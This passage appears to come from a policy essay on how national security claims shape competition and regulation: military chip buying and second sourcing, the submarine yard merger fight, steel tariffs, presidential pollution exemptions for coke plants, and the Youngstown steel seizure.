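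The terms of a settlement can also suggest whether a defense need is the real reason for it. If it is, the government should protect that need and otherwise pursue the case. The 1982 settlement comes close to this, since the breakup went ahead and the companies had to provide a contact point for the military. In 1956 the government could have looked for a way to protect the missile work and still open the market for telephone equipment. The HPE settlement terms that the court described impose no duty concerning Huawei.

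Disclosure rules would have to change before anyone could run these tests properly. The Tunney Act requires a company to report its own contacts with officials, but it does not require an agency to report what it asked another agency to do. Historians can quote Weinberger's request because he put it in a letter. According to Axios, Bondi's conversations with intelligence officials grew out of a cabinet whose members often socialize. When a defense official persuades the Justice Department not to sue, there is no settlement for a judge to review, so the cases where the national security argument worked best may have left no public record.

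## Did designation help or hurt competition in chips, shipyards and steel?

In the AT&T cases the Pentagon defended a company that already dominated its market, but the Pentagon's ordinary purchases can increase competition. A military buyer that pays high prices for a new product and insists on having two suppliers can bring companies into a market that private customers would not yet support. Military orders helped create many American chipmakers in this way in the 1960s. But if the military orders only a few units a year and nobody else wants the product, it may be able to keep only one or two companies in business. Orders for nuclear submarines, for example, support just two yards. The armed forces buy very little steel, and the government has helped that industry mainly with tariffs.

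### The first customer for chips

An integrated circuit, or chip, combines transistors and other parts on one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built one in 1958, and Robert Noyce of Fairchild soon found a practical way to manufacture them. Private customers had doubts, and IBM, then the largest private buyer of semiconductors, decided not to use chips in its new 360 series computers. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic 1988), a RAND Corporation paper, traces large-scale production to two government decisions in 1962. NASA announced that the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer would use chips, and the Air Force chose them for its Minuteman II missile.

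The armed forces wanted small, light, reliable parts and paid more for them than civilian buyers did. Estimates of what they paid for transistors in the late 1950s range from two to four times the civilian price. A company could therefore make money on a device that was still too expensive for a radio or an office machine.

Military research money achieved much less. Each service backed its own method of shrinking circuits, and the Army alone spent $26 million on its method, mainly at the electronics company RCA. Langlois and Steinmueller (1999), in *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996*, note that all these methods failed, while Texas Instruments and Fairchild succeeded without government support for their projects. They suggest that the Army and Air Force projects may even have helped RCA and Westinghouse fall behind by tying up their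 engineers.

The government also gave most of its semiconductor research money to established companies while buying most of its parts from newer ones. In 1959 AT&T's manufacturing arm and eight makers of vacuum tubes, the older technology, received 78 percent of federal research money for semiconductors, although they made only 37 percent of the industry's sales. Newer companies made 63 percent of all sales and 69 percent of sales to the military, so the Pentagon favored them only slightly when it bought parts. But a young company with a good transistor could win an order without a long record of military work.

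### The second-source rule

A missile designed around one company's chip would be in trouble if that company had a production problem or left the business. To reduce this risk, the military required a supplier to arrange a second source, meaning another American company that could make an identical part. According to Mowery's *Federal policy and the development of semiconductors, computer hardware, and computer software*, the two companies had to exchange designs and share enough knowledge of the manufacturing process for their chips to be interchangeable.

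The second-sourcing rule gave the buyer another supplier, which is the basic condition for competition. It also spread skills that a company would normally have kept to itself. AT&T's 1956 antitrust settlement had already opened the transistor patents, but second sourcing taught factories some of what a patent license does not, such as how to get a good yield from a batch of silicon.

Suppliers had reasons to accept the second-source rule. Slomovic describes small companies that had invented a new chip and wanted a large, established firm as their second source so that customers would trust the supply. Other small companies made rivals' chips as second sources and lived on the income while they built a market for their own products. By 1975, five of the ten largest American chip producers had not been among the top ten semiconductor makers a decade earlier. These rankings leave out IBM and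 AT&T, which made chips mainly for themselves.

### What happened to the government's share and to prices

The economist John Tilton estimated in 1971 the government's share of early chip purchases. Slomovic reprints his figures, which cover NASA and other agencies as well as the Pentagon.

| Year | Government share of US chip shipments | Bought by the government ($ million) | Bought by everyone else ($ million) |
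|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 100% | 4 | 0 |
| 1963 | 94% | 15 | 1 |
| 1964 | 85% | 35 | 6 |
| 1965 | 72% | 57 | 22 |
| 1966 | 53% | 78 | 70 |
| 1967 | 43% | 98 | 130 |
| 1968 | 37% | 115 | 197 |

The government's share fell even though its purchases grew almost thirtyfold, because other customers went from buying nothing to buying $197 million of chips a year. The share clearly fell, but Mowery gives a lower figure for 1965, 55 percent, so the speed of the decline is uncertain.

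Chip prices fell quickly in the same years. In May 1964, after Fairchild cut the price of some chips from $25 to $5, the trade magazine Electronics (1964) asked whether a price war had begun. Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965) projected that the average chip price would fall from $20 in 1963 to $1 in 1970.

Military orders could lead to a civilian market because chips became cheaper to make as firms produced more of them. Tilton estimated that the cost of early semiconductor devices fell by 20 to 30 percent each time the total number produced doubled. At that rate, three doublings would cut the cost by roughly half to two-thirds.

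Sales of silicon transistors, which the military preferred because they worked over a wider range of temperatures, allow a rough check of Tilton's rule. Langlois and Steinmueller give an average price of $17.81 in 1957, when American companies sold a million of them. By the end of 1965 the companies had sold about 500 million. For that increase, roughly nine doublings, the rule predicts a 1965 price between $0.72 and $2.39. The actual price was $0.86.

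The fit is good, but practice was not the only cause. Fairchild's planar process, a way of making many transistors in one batch, greatly reduced the cost of silicon devices. Rivalry probably squeezed profit margins too. The price of germanium transistors, which were common in portable radios, fell much less over the same years, from $1.85 to $0.50. But the planar process did not suit germanium, so the difference is not clear evidence of the military's influence. Fairchild had developed the process with its own money but with the military market in view, so the invention also owed something to the prospect of military orders.

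### Europe and Japan without the Pentagon

European defense ministries, by contrast, gave most of their research money and orders to established suppliers, and in the 1960s Britain and France encouraged mergers among their computer and semiconductor companies. Langlois and Steinmueller, drawing on Tilton, conclude that these mergers reduced competition at home and produced national champions that could not compete with American companies. They also caution that Europe had less military demand and a smaller computer industry. European chipmakers might have struggled even without the mergers.

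Japan had even less military demand for chips than Europe, and it largely kept foreign chipmakers from setting up there until the mid-1970s. Yet several Japanese electronics companies competed hard with one another. Between 1978 and 1989 the Japanese share of world chip sales rose from 20 to 47 percent, while the American share fell from 74 to 45 percent. Vigorous competition evidently did not require a military buyer, and military buying in the 1960s did not protect American companies in the 1980s.

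### When chips became an industry to protect

By 1978 the government was buying about a tenth of American chips, and the special parts made for it lagged behind commercial ones. The Pentagon responded with a program to develop very fast chips for weapons. The program was supposed to cost slightly more than $200 million over six years, but according to Mowery it took ten years, cost nearly $900 million and missed its objectives.

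Its rules also reversed the logic of second sourcing. The Pentagon wanted defense contractors to share the new designs but restricted commercial use because it feared the Soviet Union would copy them. The companies wanted to sell the technology commercially and keep it from rivals. Intel refused to join. The Pentagon bought so little of the industry's output that it could no longer persuade the best companies to work on its terms.

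Meanwhile, Japanese memory chips were taking sales from American companies, and the government began to treat the civilian industry as a defense asset. *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025) points out that the United States has no single national policy on semiconductors. In the 1980s it tried several measures at once. In 1984 Congress reduced the antitrust risk of joint research so that competitors could pool some of their work. In 1986 Japan signed an agreement meant to stop its companies from selling chips abroad below cost and to open its own market to foreign chips. Such an agreement protects American makers of memory chips but may raise the price of memory for American computer companies.

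The most ambitious measure was Sematech, a research consortium that 14 American companies founded in 1987. Together they had more than 80 percent of the country's chipmaking capacity. The federal government paid half of its initial $200 million annual budget, after the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, argued that the military depended on a healthy civilian chip industry.

Sematech's founders intended to share manufacturing know-how, but competing companies would not give up their secrets. The consortium turned instead to helping chipmakers work with their equipment suppliers. Three members left in 1991 and 1992. By 1997 federal funding had ended and the consortium had invited foreign chipmakers to join.

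Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, compared the accounts of Sematech members with those of other American semiconductor companies. Members should have spent more on research than they otherwise would if Sematech committed them to work that also benefited outsiders, and less if it let them stop duplicating one another's work. Irwin and Klenow estimated that membership reduced companies' research spending. Companies that save money by sharing research have a reason to pay for the sharing themselves, so the subsidy may not have been needed. The consortium's survival without federal money supports that reading.

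Lower spending is harder to interpret as evidence about competition. Companies may spend less because they avoid repeating each other's experiments or because they have quietly agreed not to compete in research. The members' refusal to share their know-how makes such an agreement less likely. An earlier evaluation, described in the National Research Council's *Securing the Future* (2003), does not settle this because it did not measure how membership changed companies' own research spending.

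American chipmakers did recover in the early 1990s. Mowery attributes much of the improvement to the decline of Japanese manufacturers and to new chipmakers in South Korea and Taiwan that bought American equipment. Sematech may have helped with the equipment, but its effects remain in dispute. The wider case for subsidies, which returned to prominence before the government took a stake in Intel in 2025, is also disputed. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024) set out the opposing arguments in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*. Subsidies can divert resources to less efficient companies and provoke other countries to match them, but they can also benefit the world if knowledge gained in one country's factories spreads to others.

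### One buyer and two submarine yards

After the Cold War, the Pentagon had less money for weapons and encouraged its suppliers to merge. Marine Link, a shipping news site, counted 20 top defense contractors before the mergers and six after.

The two yards that could build nuclear submarines also nearly combined. In April 2001 General Dynamics, which already owned Electric Boat, agreed to buy Newport News for $2.1 billion in cash plus about $500 million of debt. The Pentagon had rejected a similar bid two years earlier. Marine Link's *Pentagon Expected To OK NNS Deal* reported that many people expected approval this time, reasoning that the military was the only major customer and that there was too little submarine work for two yards. The chief executive of General Dynamics called the businesses "complementary, as opposed to competitive", since they were already building the new Virginia-class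 submarine together.

In May another defense contractor, Northrop Grumman, made a rival offer for Newport News. General Dynamics warned that Northrop could gain a monopoly in large surface ships. Northrop replied that the General Dynamics deal would combine the only two American makers of nuclear submarines.

The Pentagon sided with Northrop, and on its recommendation the Justice Department sued on October 23, 2001, to block General Dynamics' bid for Newport News (CNNMoney, *DOD backs Northrop*, 2001). The department argued in its complaint that the merged company would face no competition for submarines and would control what both yards had learned about making them quiet. Builders of surface warships were starting to use the same knowledge, for instance in propeller design, and the department said the merged company would have an incentive to withhold it from competing builders. General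 Dynamics withdrew, and Northrop bought Newport News in November.

This case is hard to reconcile with the view that defense status shields companies from antitrust law. The Pentagon took a very different position than it had on AT&T, probably because of its own interest. AT&T was running a network that already worked, and a breakup threatened to disrupt it. A submarine monopoly would have removed the Navy's only alternative supplier. If one company had owned both yards, the Navy could not have disciplined Electric Boat by moving orders to Newport News, as it did in 1981. The Navy and the antitrust authorities also wanted the same outcome, because only the Navy would have paid the higher price.

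The decision may not have preserved much competition, because two companies building the same submarine together do not bid against each other for it. The Navy did keep the possibility of a rival, which gives it some leverage in negotiations. There are still only two nuclear yards today, and their attack submarines arrive years late. A single yard might have cost less by using its workforce more fully, or it might have delivered even later.

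### Tariffs for an industry the military barely uses

When President Trump announced tariffs on steel and aluminum in March 2018, he called the two metals "the bedrock of our defense industrial base," according to the fact-checking organization PolitiFact. The Section 232 tariffs were 25 percent on most imported steel and 10 percent on aluminum, though the president temporarily exempted some countries.

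The Commerce Department based its argument on the health of the whole steel industry, which it said needed to run at 80 percent of capacity or more to survive in the long term. Mills ran at 70.5 percent in 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commerce Determines Steel and Aluminum Imports Threaten to Impair National Security*. The government could close the gap by keeping out enough foreign steel so that American mills filled more orders.

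Defense Secretary James Mattis was more guarded. In a memo to the Commerce Department, the Department of Defense agreed that imports based on unfair trade practices impaired national security. But it estimated that the military needed only about 3 percent of American steel production and did not believe that imports affected its ability to get that steel. At the 2016 operating rate, that would be roughly 2 percent of what the mills could make.

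The 3 percent figure does not refute the case for tariffs, because a mill cannot stay open on military orders alone and the armed forces therefore depend on a large enough civilian market. An average for all steel can also conceal a shortage of one grade, such as armor plate. But a tariff on most imported steel is a poorly targeted way to protect a few special products. The terms were also looser than in chips, where a company that wanted a missile contract in the 1960s had to equip a competitor. Steelmakers benefited from the tariff whether or not they made anything for the Pentagon.

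The US International Trade Commission measured the tariffs' effects from 2018 to 2021. It found that they reduced steel imports by 24 percent and that American importers bore nearly the full cost, with the price they paid rising about 1 percent for each 1 percent of tariff, according to the trade publication SteelOrbis. The average US steel price rose only 2.4 percent, according to the Tax Foundation's *How the Section 232 Tariffs on Steel and Aluminum Harmed the Economy* (2024). Most steel sold in the country was domestic, and many imports were not subject to the tariff.

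The commission found that domestic steel output rose, and that domestic aluminum output was 3.6 percent, or $0.9 billion, higher in 2021 than it would have been without the tariffs. But the output of companies that make things out of metal was $3.5 billion lower that year, a fall of 0.6 percent on average, according to a summary by MSCI, a trade group for the metals industry.

The Economic Policy Institute, which supports the tariffs, found no meaningful effect on the prices of goods made with steel. The commission's estimate was similar, a rise of 0.2 percent. The disagreement is about output, because a tiny average loss spread over very large industries can outweigh a visible gain in a small one. Estimates of jobs vary more widely, so they are a weak argument for either side. The Tax Foundation calculated that repeal would create more than 4,000 jobs, but it also cited work by the economists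 Lydia Cox and Kadee Russ that put the losses as high as 75,000.

Supporters' better objection, made in the Alliance for American Manufacturing's *AAM Statement*, is that the commission's study left out new investment in factories and any effect on national security. Security was the legal reason for the tariffs, so a study without it can show what they cost and who paid, but not whether they worked. The estimates also stop in 2021 and reflect the 2018 tariffs, which makes them a poor guide to the effect of higher rates.

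The tariffs weakened foreign competition in steel without adding any domestic competitors. The Economic Policy Institute reports that imports fell from 35 percent of the steel Americans used in 2017 to 26 percent in 2019. A car company that disliked an American mill's price could still try another American mill, but the tariffs had made foreign steel more expensive, which weakened the company's threat to buy abroad.

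### What a second supplier costs

Production costs fall with experience in both chipmaking and submarine building, but a second supplier was affordable in chips and is expensive in submarines, mostly because the chip market grew faster.

Suppose, for illustration, that a yard's cost per submarine falls by 15 percent each time it doubles the number it has built. If two yards split the work evenly, each has half the experience of a single yard, so each is one doubling behind. Its submarines cost 1 ÷ 0.85 times as much, or about 18 percent more. Splitting the work saves the Navy money only if a single yard without a competitor would have raised its price by more than that. It may well have done so, but the Navy cannot find out without giving up the second yard.

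Chip shipments grew from $4 million to $312 million in six years, more than six doublings, and the number of chips grew even faster because prices were falling. A company with half the market was therefore only about a year behind where it would have been as the only producer. Second sourcing shortened the lag because the two companies shared some of what they had learned. The submarine yards together build about one attack submarine a year, so a yard that has fallen a doubling behind in cumulative output may take decades to catch up.

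Civilian customers also let the Pentagon switch suppliers without putting the loser out of business, since a chip company that lost a missile order could sell to computer makers. Newport News could not replace lost submarine work this way, because nuclear submarines have no civilian buyers. The Navy therefore has to divide orders to keep both yards open, and a yard that knows this has less to fear from losing.

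Growth also explains why the Pentagon could not repeat its success in chips. Civilian demand paid for all those rivals, but it also made the military a small customer whose conditions the industry could ignore. A government that wants to create competition through its purchases has to set conditions early, while it still buys most of the output.

### Better tests

Chips offer the best chance of measuring the effect of the military's buying rules, because the military bought so many different parts. Contract records could show which chips had a second source and when it began production. If the second-source rule created competition, chips with a second source should have fallen in price faster than similar single-maker chips from the same years, and more companies should still have been selling them five years later. The comparison would need to include chips that commercial customers ordered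 first, since companies sometimes found second sources without any order from the Pentagon.

Submarines are harder to assess because the Navy signs so few contracts. Destroyers would add some evidence, since the Navy has had more than one yard to choose from. A useful test would compare ship prices when yards bid against each other with prices when the Navy shared out the work, after allowing for inflation, design changes and the number of ships each yard had already built. If bidding did not lower prices by more than the cost of lost practice, General Dynamics was right that the merger would have harmed nobody.

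The government exempted some steel importers from the tariff, product by product. Researchers could compare products that received these exclusions with similar ones that did not, looking at prices, new investment and the number of American mills making each. They should report separately on the steel grades that the military buys. If the tariffs strengthened the defense industrial base, mills should have added capacity in those grades, and the Pentagon should have more qualified suppliers of armor plate than it had in 2018.

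## Do local communities lose their say? Coke ovens and chip plants

Everyone who buys metal shares the cost of the steel tariffs, but the harm from relaxing a pollution rule falls mostly on the people who live beside the plant. In 2025 every American producer of coke, the fuel for blast furnaces, asked for relief from a pollution rule on national security grounds, and President Trump granted it. The year before, Congress had exempted many new chip plants from federal environmental review. In both industries residents lost federal procedures, but states and counties kept nearly all of their own powers, so how much say residents still have depends a good deal on where they live.

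### A power no president had used

Section 112 of the Clean Air Act covers 188 hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and mercury. The EPA sets a standard for each type of plant, based on the greatest reduction in emissions it considers achievable. Existing plants must usually comply within three years.

Paragraph (i)(4) of that section lets the President exempt a plant from a standard for up to two years if he determines both that the technology to meet it is not available and that the exemption is in the country's national security interests. He can renew the exemption any number of times, for up to two years each time, and must report each exemption and renewal to Congress. The paragraph does not require him to hold a hearing, publish evidence or consult the EPA.

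No president used this power until April 2025, when Trump exempted 68 coal-fired power plants. By October 2026 he had exempted 202 facilities in 39 states and Puerto Rico, according to the New York Times investigation *How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass* (Lipton and Joselow, 2026). About 3.3 million people live within three miles of at least one. The list includes chemical plants, warehouses that sterilize medical devices, and two entire industries at the start of the steelmaking chain.

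One of these industries processes taconite, a low-grade iron ore. E&E News' *Enviros sue Trump over pollution pass for iron ore processors* reported that Trump exempted all eight mills from the rule on July 17, 2025. The rule would have forced the six mills on Minnesota's Iron Range to release less mercury. Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota taconite plants get reprieve from mercury pollution limit after Trump order* quotes his reason, that the steel goes into "national defense systems, critical infrastructure, and a broad range of industrial applications", a description that would fit almost any basic material.

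### One delay, two procedures

The other industry makes coke by baking coal in sealed ovens. Gas leaks from the oven doors and lids, and it also escapes when workers push the finished coke out. The EPA has called these emissions "among the most toxic of all air pollutants". It tightened the rules for coke ovens in 2024, after residents' groups sued over years of delay and won a court order.

In March 2025 the EPA announced that it would reconsider the new rule, and it gave companies until the end of the month to request presidential exemptions. *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), which the Greater-Birmingham Alliance to Stop Pollution filed with seven other groups, reports that all five companies that run American coke plants sent requests on March 31, the deadline, and that the EPA did not ask the public for its views on the requests.

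In July the EPA itself postponed the coke deadlines by two years. Groups sued, and the agency took written comments and held a public hearing. On October 2 it signed a withdrawal of the delay, saying it did not believe the plants "would face significant immediate compliance challenges". Earthjustice's *EPA Reverses Course on Toxic Emissions from Steel Industry Coke Ovens* quotes a lawyer for the Clean Air Council, one of the groups, calling the withdrawal a win for "the legitimacy of the public participation process".

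Seven weeks later, on November 21, Trump gave all eleven coke plants the same two years by proclamation, without a hearing or a comment period. Two weeks after that, the Federal Register published the EPA's finding that the plants did not need the time.

This is one of the closest comparisons available on the subject, because the EPA and the President each ordered a delay of the same length, to the same rule, for the same plants. Under the EPA's procedure, residents could testify and sue under familiar law, and the agency withdrew its delay after three months. Under the President's procedure, residents learned of the delay only after it had been granted. The comparison is imperfect, since the EPA may have withdrawn its delay because it expected to lose in court, or because it knew that the companies' requests were already waiting at the White House.

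### When is a technology "not available"?

In his proclamation *Regulatory Relief for Certain Stationary Sources To Promote American Coke Oven Processing* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump determined that the technology the coke oven rule required "does not exist in a commercially viable form". He warned that the rule could close plants and so weaken the supply of steel for defense. He also stated that about 70 percent of all steel depends on coke. That is roughly true worldwide, but most American steel comes from electric furnaces that melt scrap. Reilly (2025), in *Trump admin flip-flops again on coke industry break*, noted that the White House seemed to exaggerate coke's importance to American steelmaking.

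The residents' complaint covers the suspended requirements one at a time. Six of the eleven plants, including the largest, would have had to measure benzene along their fences with small tubes that absorb the chemical and are then sent to a laboratory. Oil refineries already use this method, and four of the six coke plants used it for six months in 2022 at the EPA's request. Operators meet the limits on leaks from doors and lids mainly through maintenance. One requirement at the other five plants was that a qualified observer check the smoke by eye every 15 seconds.

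Companies read the word "available" more broadly. FMMI, a copper smelter, argued in its own request that a technology is not available if it is "radically cost-ineffective". This reading of the statute is reasonable, since a device that would bankrupt every buyer is of little use. But it does little to help the coke producers, because the EPA had concluded that they could meet the new limits without installing new controls. Cost could justify the exemption only if the agency's estimates were badly wrong.

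By the same estimates, the exemption may have added little pollution around the coke plants. The EPA did not expect the tighter leak limits to reduce emissions, because plants were already below them, but the limits would have stopped emissions from rising later. Residents certainly lost access to benzene readings that would have gone into a public database. Members of the suing groups had planned to use the readings to decide when to stay indoors. A plant with high readings would also have had to find the cause and fix it. The loss is probably larger around the taconite mills, since that rule would have required a cut in mercury.

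### The argument in court

Environmental and residents' groups have brought five suits over the exemptions in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The Clean Air Act sets out how to challenge the EPA's decisions but not the President's. The groups therefore rely on an older doctrine that lets a judge stop an official who exceeds the powers a statute gives.

In the case over chemical plants, the U.S. Department of Justice argues in its *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that Congress deliberately left presidential exemptions off the list of reviewable decisions, and required a report to Congress because it meant to supervise them itself. Even if a judge may review an exemption, the department says, the judge can ask only whether the President made the two determinations and kept to the two-year limit, not whether the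 determinations were true. It says that checking their truth would require "mind-boggling discovery" about a whole industry.

The groups reply that under this reading a president could exempt anyone by making the required statements. Their case is stronger on technology than on security, where judges tend to defer. Whether a plant can buy a benzene tube is a question of fact, and in the coke case the government's own experts had answered it.

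The government makes a narrower argument in the same motion that could matter more to particular towns. It contends that the groups have no standing to challenge the exemptions of 39 of the 50 chemical plants covered by Trump's proclamation, because they have not shown that those plants harm their members. If the judge agreed, an unlawful exemption could remain in force wherever no member of a suing group lived near the plant.

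Delay also favors the government, which asked the court to pause the coke, taconite and sterilizer cases until the judge decided the one about chemical plants. In the Greater-Birmingham Alliance to Stop Pollution's *Coke Ovens Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Consolidation and Abeyance* (2026), the coke groups objected that many of the exemptions end in July 2027 and could expire before a ruling. SunCoke, which owns five of the plants, and two industry groups have asked to join the case on the government's side. The suits were still open in August 2026, according to Just Security's *Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions* (2026), by an NRDC lawyer who works on them.

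States have played a smaller part. Twelve backed the challengers in an earlier case over the coal plants, described in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Air Alliance Houston v. Trump*. Judge Paul Friedman paused that case in September 2025 because the EPA was rewriting the underlying rules, which might make the dispute moot.

Congress could also step in. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island, who filed a brief in the chemical plant case, called Trump's proclamation "a cartoon version of presidential authority", according to E&E News' *Whitehouse files court brief against EPA pollution exemptions* (2026). In April 2026 he introduced a bill that would require Congress to approve such exemptions, which now stand if Congress does nothing.

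### Clairton after the explosion

U.S. Steel's Clairton Coke Works, on the Monongahela River south of Pittsburgh, is the largest coke plant in North America. On August 11, 2025, an explosion there killed two workers and injured at least ten others. The company said a gas valve had failed during preparations for maintenance. Federal safety investigators opened inquiries, and the Allegheny County Health Department advised people within a mile to stay indoors.

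The 2024 rule covered pollution, not gas valve safety, and would not have prevented the explosion. But under the rule's original deadline, U.S. Steel would have been sampling benzene at the fence since July 7. The explosion happened during the EPA's own three-month postponement, when the company had no duty to collect those samples.

Allegheny is one of two Pennsylvania counties that run their own air pollution programs. Its health department writes rules, issues permits, inspects plants and imposes fines. In 2018 it fined U.S. Steel more than $1 million and threatened to make the company idle its worst ovens. That December a fire at Clairton disabled equipment that removes sulfur from the plant's gas, and U.S. Steel kept the ovens running for months without it. Two environmental groups sued the company under the Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens enforce its standards, and the county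 joined them. In 2024 U.S. Steel agreed to pay a $5 million penalty and improve the plant.

The presidential exemption removed a narrow set of requirements from this system.

| Rule or power | After the exemption of November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Benzene monitoring at the fence (2024 rule) | Suspended for two years |
| Tighter limits on leaks, new limits for stacks (2024 rule) | Suspended for two years |
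| Older federal standards for coke ovens | Still in force |
| County permits, inspections and fines | Unchanged |
| Citizen suits under the Clean Air Act | Available for the older standards, not the suspended ones |
| Federal workplace safety law | Unchanged |

The county could write its own benzene monitoring rule, but that would take years and probably lead to a fight with U.S. Steel, which has contested the county's fines and rules before. Many states also restrict how far their regulators may go beyond federal standards. The county's strongest threat is still to order ovens idled, although the federal government now has a say over U.S. Steel's plants through a golden share.

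### Chip plants and the lost federal review

A new chip plant can use millions of gallons of water a day and handles many toxic chemicals. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 offered companies billions of dollars to build such plants. Projects that took the money became subject to the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), because a large federal grant can count as a major federal action.

Neighbors who sue under NEPA must sue the agency that approved the grant or permit, not the company, and argue that the agency studied the environmental effects badly. If they win, a judge can set the approval aside until the agency redoes the study. This gives neighbors bargaining power mainly because delay is expensive.

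The Building Chips in America Act, signed in October 2024, closed that route for many plants. A subsidized project is exempt from NEPA if construction began by the end of 2024, if the only federal help is a loan or loan guarantee, or if federal money covers no more than a tenth of the cost. A $20 billion plant started in 2025 would be exempt with a $1.9 billion grant but not with a $2.1 billion one. The agency doesn't have to write a study for an exempt plant, so residents have no study to challenge.

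Supporters in both parties argued that construction could otherwise stop for months while officials studied sites that builders had already cleared. They had a point, since a study is of little use by then. The law did not change the Clean Air Act or the Clean Water Act, and the plants still need permits under both. NEPA suits have also become harder to win. In a 2025 case about a Utah railway, the Supreme Court told judges to defer heavily to agencies on what an environmental study should contain.

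### Micron's plant in New York

Micron, which makes memory chips, plans up to four factories in Clay, a town north of Syracuse, but had not started building by the end of 2024. The site contains wetlands, and filling them requires a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, a federal decision separate from any subsidy.

New York also has its own review law, which is stronger than NEPA in one respect. NEPA only requires federal agencies to study the harm a project would do, while New York's law also requires state and local agencies to reduce that harm as far as practicable before they approve the project. Residents who think an agency has failed to do this can sue it in state court.

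Onondaga County's industrial development agency led the state review of Micron's project. It published a draft study in June 2025, took public comments and finished in November. Micron broke ground in January 2026, more than three years after it announced the project. In Boise, Idaho, where state law requires no such review, Micron announced a plant in September 2022 and was building it by the end of 2023. The company is based in Boise and already had a campus there, so the review explains only part of the difference. Still, people who put security first will find the New York timetable alarming.

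The people of Clay kept their hearings, but the agency that held them was hardly neutral, since it had assembled the land for the site and offered Micron large tax breaks. A local body that competes for a factory may examine it less strictly than a distant one with nothing to gain.

Arizona, Texas and Ohio, where chipmakers have also won federal money for large plants, have no general review law like New York's. State officials still issue air and water permits, towns control zoning unless the state overrides them, and utility commissions decide how much of the cost of new power lines other customers pay. But each of these bodies looks at only one part of the project. If NEPA doesn't apply to a plant in one of these states, no agency has to study its effects on water, air, traffic and housing together and publish the result before construction starts.

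### How much the surviving powers are worth

The air exemptions are temporary and leave the older standards in place, as their defenders stress, but a president can renew them, and the EPA is rewriting some of the rules in the meantime. Lipton and Joselow report that the two-year exemptions gave Trump time to fill the agency with people who had lobbied for the industries it regulates, and that these appointees then began weakening the rules. The Clean Air Act lets the EPA suspend a rule for at most three months while reconsidering it. A presidential exemption lasts eight times as long, which is why the coke groups call it a pretext. Residents regain a say when the EPA moves to repeal a rule, because it must take public comments first and they can sue over the result, but by then the plants will have gone years without meeting the rule.

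State law is a better defense, though a limited one. In April 2026 a faulty valve at one of the exempted plants, a sterilizing plant near Richmond, Virginia, released 580 pounds of ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer. The plant's state permit allows 400 pounds a year. The exemption did not change that permit, and the public knows the size of the leak from state records. But a permit does not by itself give neighbors a monitor at the fence.

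Jobs and tax revenue are also local benefits, and Clairton would suffer badly if the plant closed. But the jobs argument is weak for coke, because the EPA's estimates imply that compliance threatened few jobs. The benefits and the risks also fall on different people. According to NRDC's *Greater-Birmingham Alliance to Stop Pollution, et al. v. Trump, et al*, the EPA estimated in 2024 that the cancer risk from coke ovens was highest for Black and low-income people. A community might reasonably accept that risk in return for wages and taxes, but a public hearing is one of the few ways to find out whether it does, and the presidential procedure does not include one.

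### Measuring the effect on neighbors

The 2022 benzene readings from four coke plants, including Clairton, provide a baseline. If an independent laboratory repeated the six months of sampling during the exemption, residents would know whether benzene levels at the fence had risen. The laboratory could put sampling tubes on public land nearby without the company's consent.

All the coke plants are exempt, so there are no non-exempt coke plants to compare them with. Chemical plants allow a better comparison because Trump exempted 50 of them in July 2025 and about 20 more in July 2026, while most have no exemption. Researchers could track reported emissions, inspections and fines in all three groups. If exemption affects these measures, the first group should start to differ from the second about a year before the second starts to differ from the rest.

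A comparison of exempt and non-exempt plants would have to account for how companies came to be exempt. ProPublica found that more than 70 of the exempted facilities had faced formal enforcement by the EPA in the previous five years, so the worst performers may have been the most likely to apply. Other plants had already reported emissions low enough to comply. Enforcement is also a poor measure by itself, because a general retreat would cut fines at every plant, exempt or not. Lipton and Joselow describe an EPA official who pressed staff to pull back on enforcement. County and state inspection records would help to separate the effect of the exemptions from the effect of a general retreat.

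For chip plants, a fair comparison would match subsidized sites in states with their own review law to similar sites in states without one. It should record how long approval took, what each company changed after public comment, and how many pollution violations followed in the first five years. If the New York sites took longer but ended up with the same designs and violations, the case for dropping the federal review would be much stronger.

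## Can a strategic plant or company close? Steel, Intel and British shipyards

Allegheny County's strongest threat against the Clairton coke works is an order to idle its ovens, which is credible only if the plant can stop. Governments that depend on a plant have kept it running in four main ways: seizing it, taking a veto over its closure, making it expensive for the owner to leave the business, or promising it enough work to survive. Different people pay in each case. A veto over a steel mill's closure costs the government almost nothing, while guaranteed work for a shipyard appears in the budget every year, so officials have more reason to ask whether the shipyard is worth keeping.

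### Truman and the steel mills

In the spring of 1952, during the Korean War, the United Steelworkers announced a strike. A federal wage board had recommended a raise, but the steel companies refused to pay it unless the government let them raise prices by more than its price controls allowed. President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over the mills. Truman believed a slowdown would undermine the war effort, according to Teaching American History's student introduction to the case, *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

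Little changed inside the mills. Sawyer asked the company presidents to stay on as managers for the government, and the same workers went on making steel. The companies objected mainly because the government could now settle the wage dispute with their money.

The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 gave Truman another way to delay the strike. It provided for sending strikers back to work for 80 days, but Congress had passed it over his veto and unions hated it. His defenders pointed out that the union had already postponed the strike for more than 80 days at his request.

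The companies sued, and on June 2, 1952, the Supreme Court ruled for them, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion held that a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to take private property, and that neither had authorized Truman's seizure. The Defense Production Act then included a power to requisition property, which lapsed a year later, but the government admitted that it had not met the conditions for using it. Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes when it wrote the Taft-Hartley Act, but decided against it.

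Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but gave his own reasons, and judges now rely on his opinion more than on Black's. Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, began by observing that vague presidential powers hold "both practical advantages and grave dangers for the country". He had advised a president himself, as Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general. His test asks what Congress has done:

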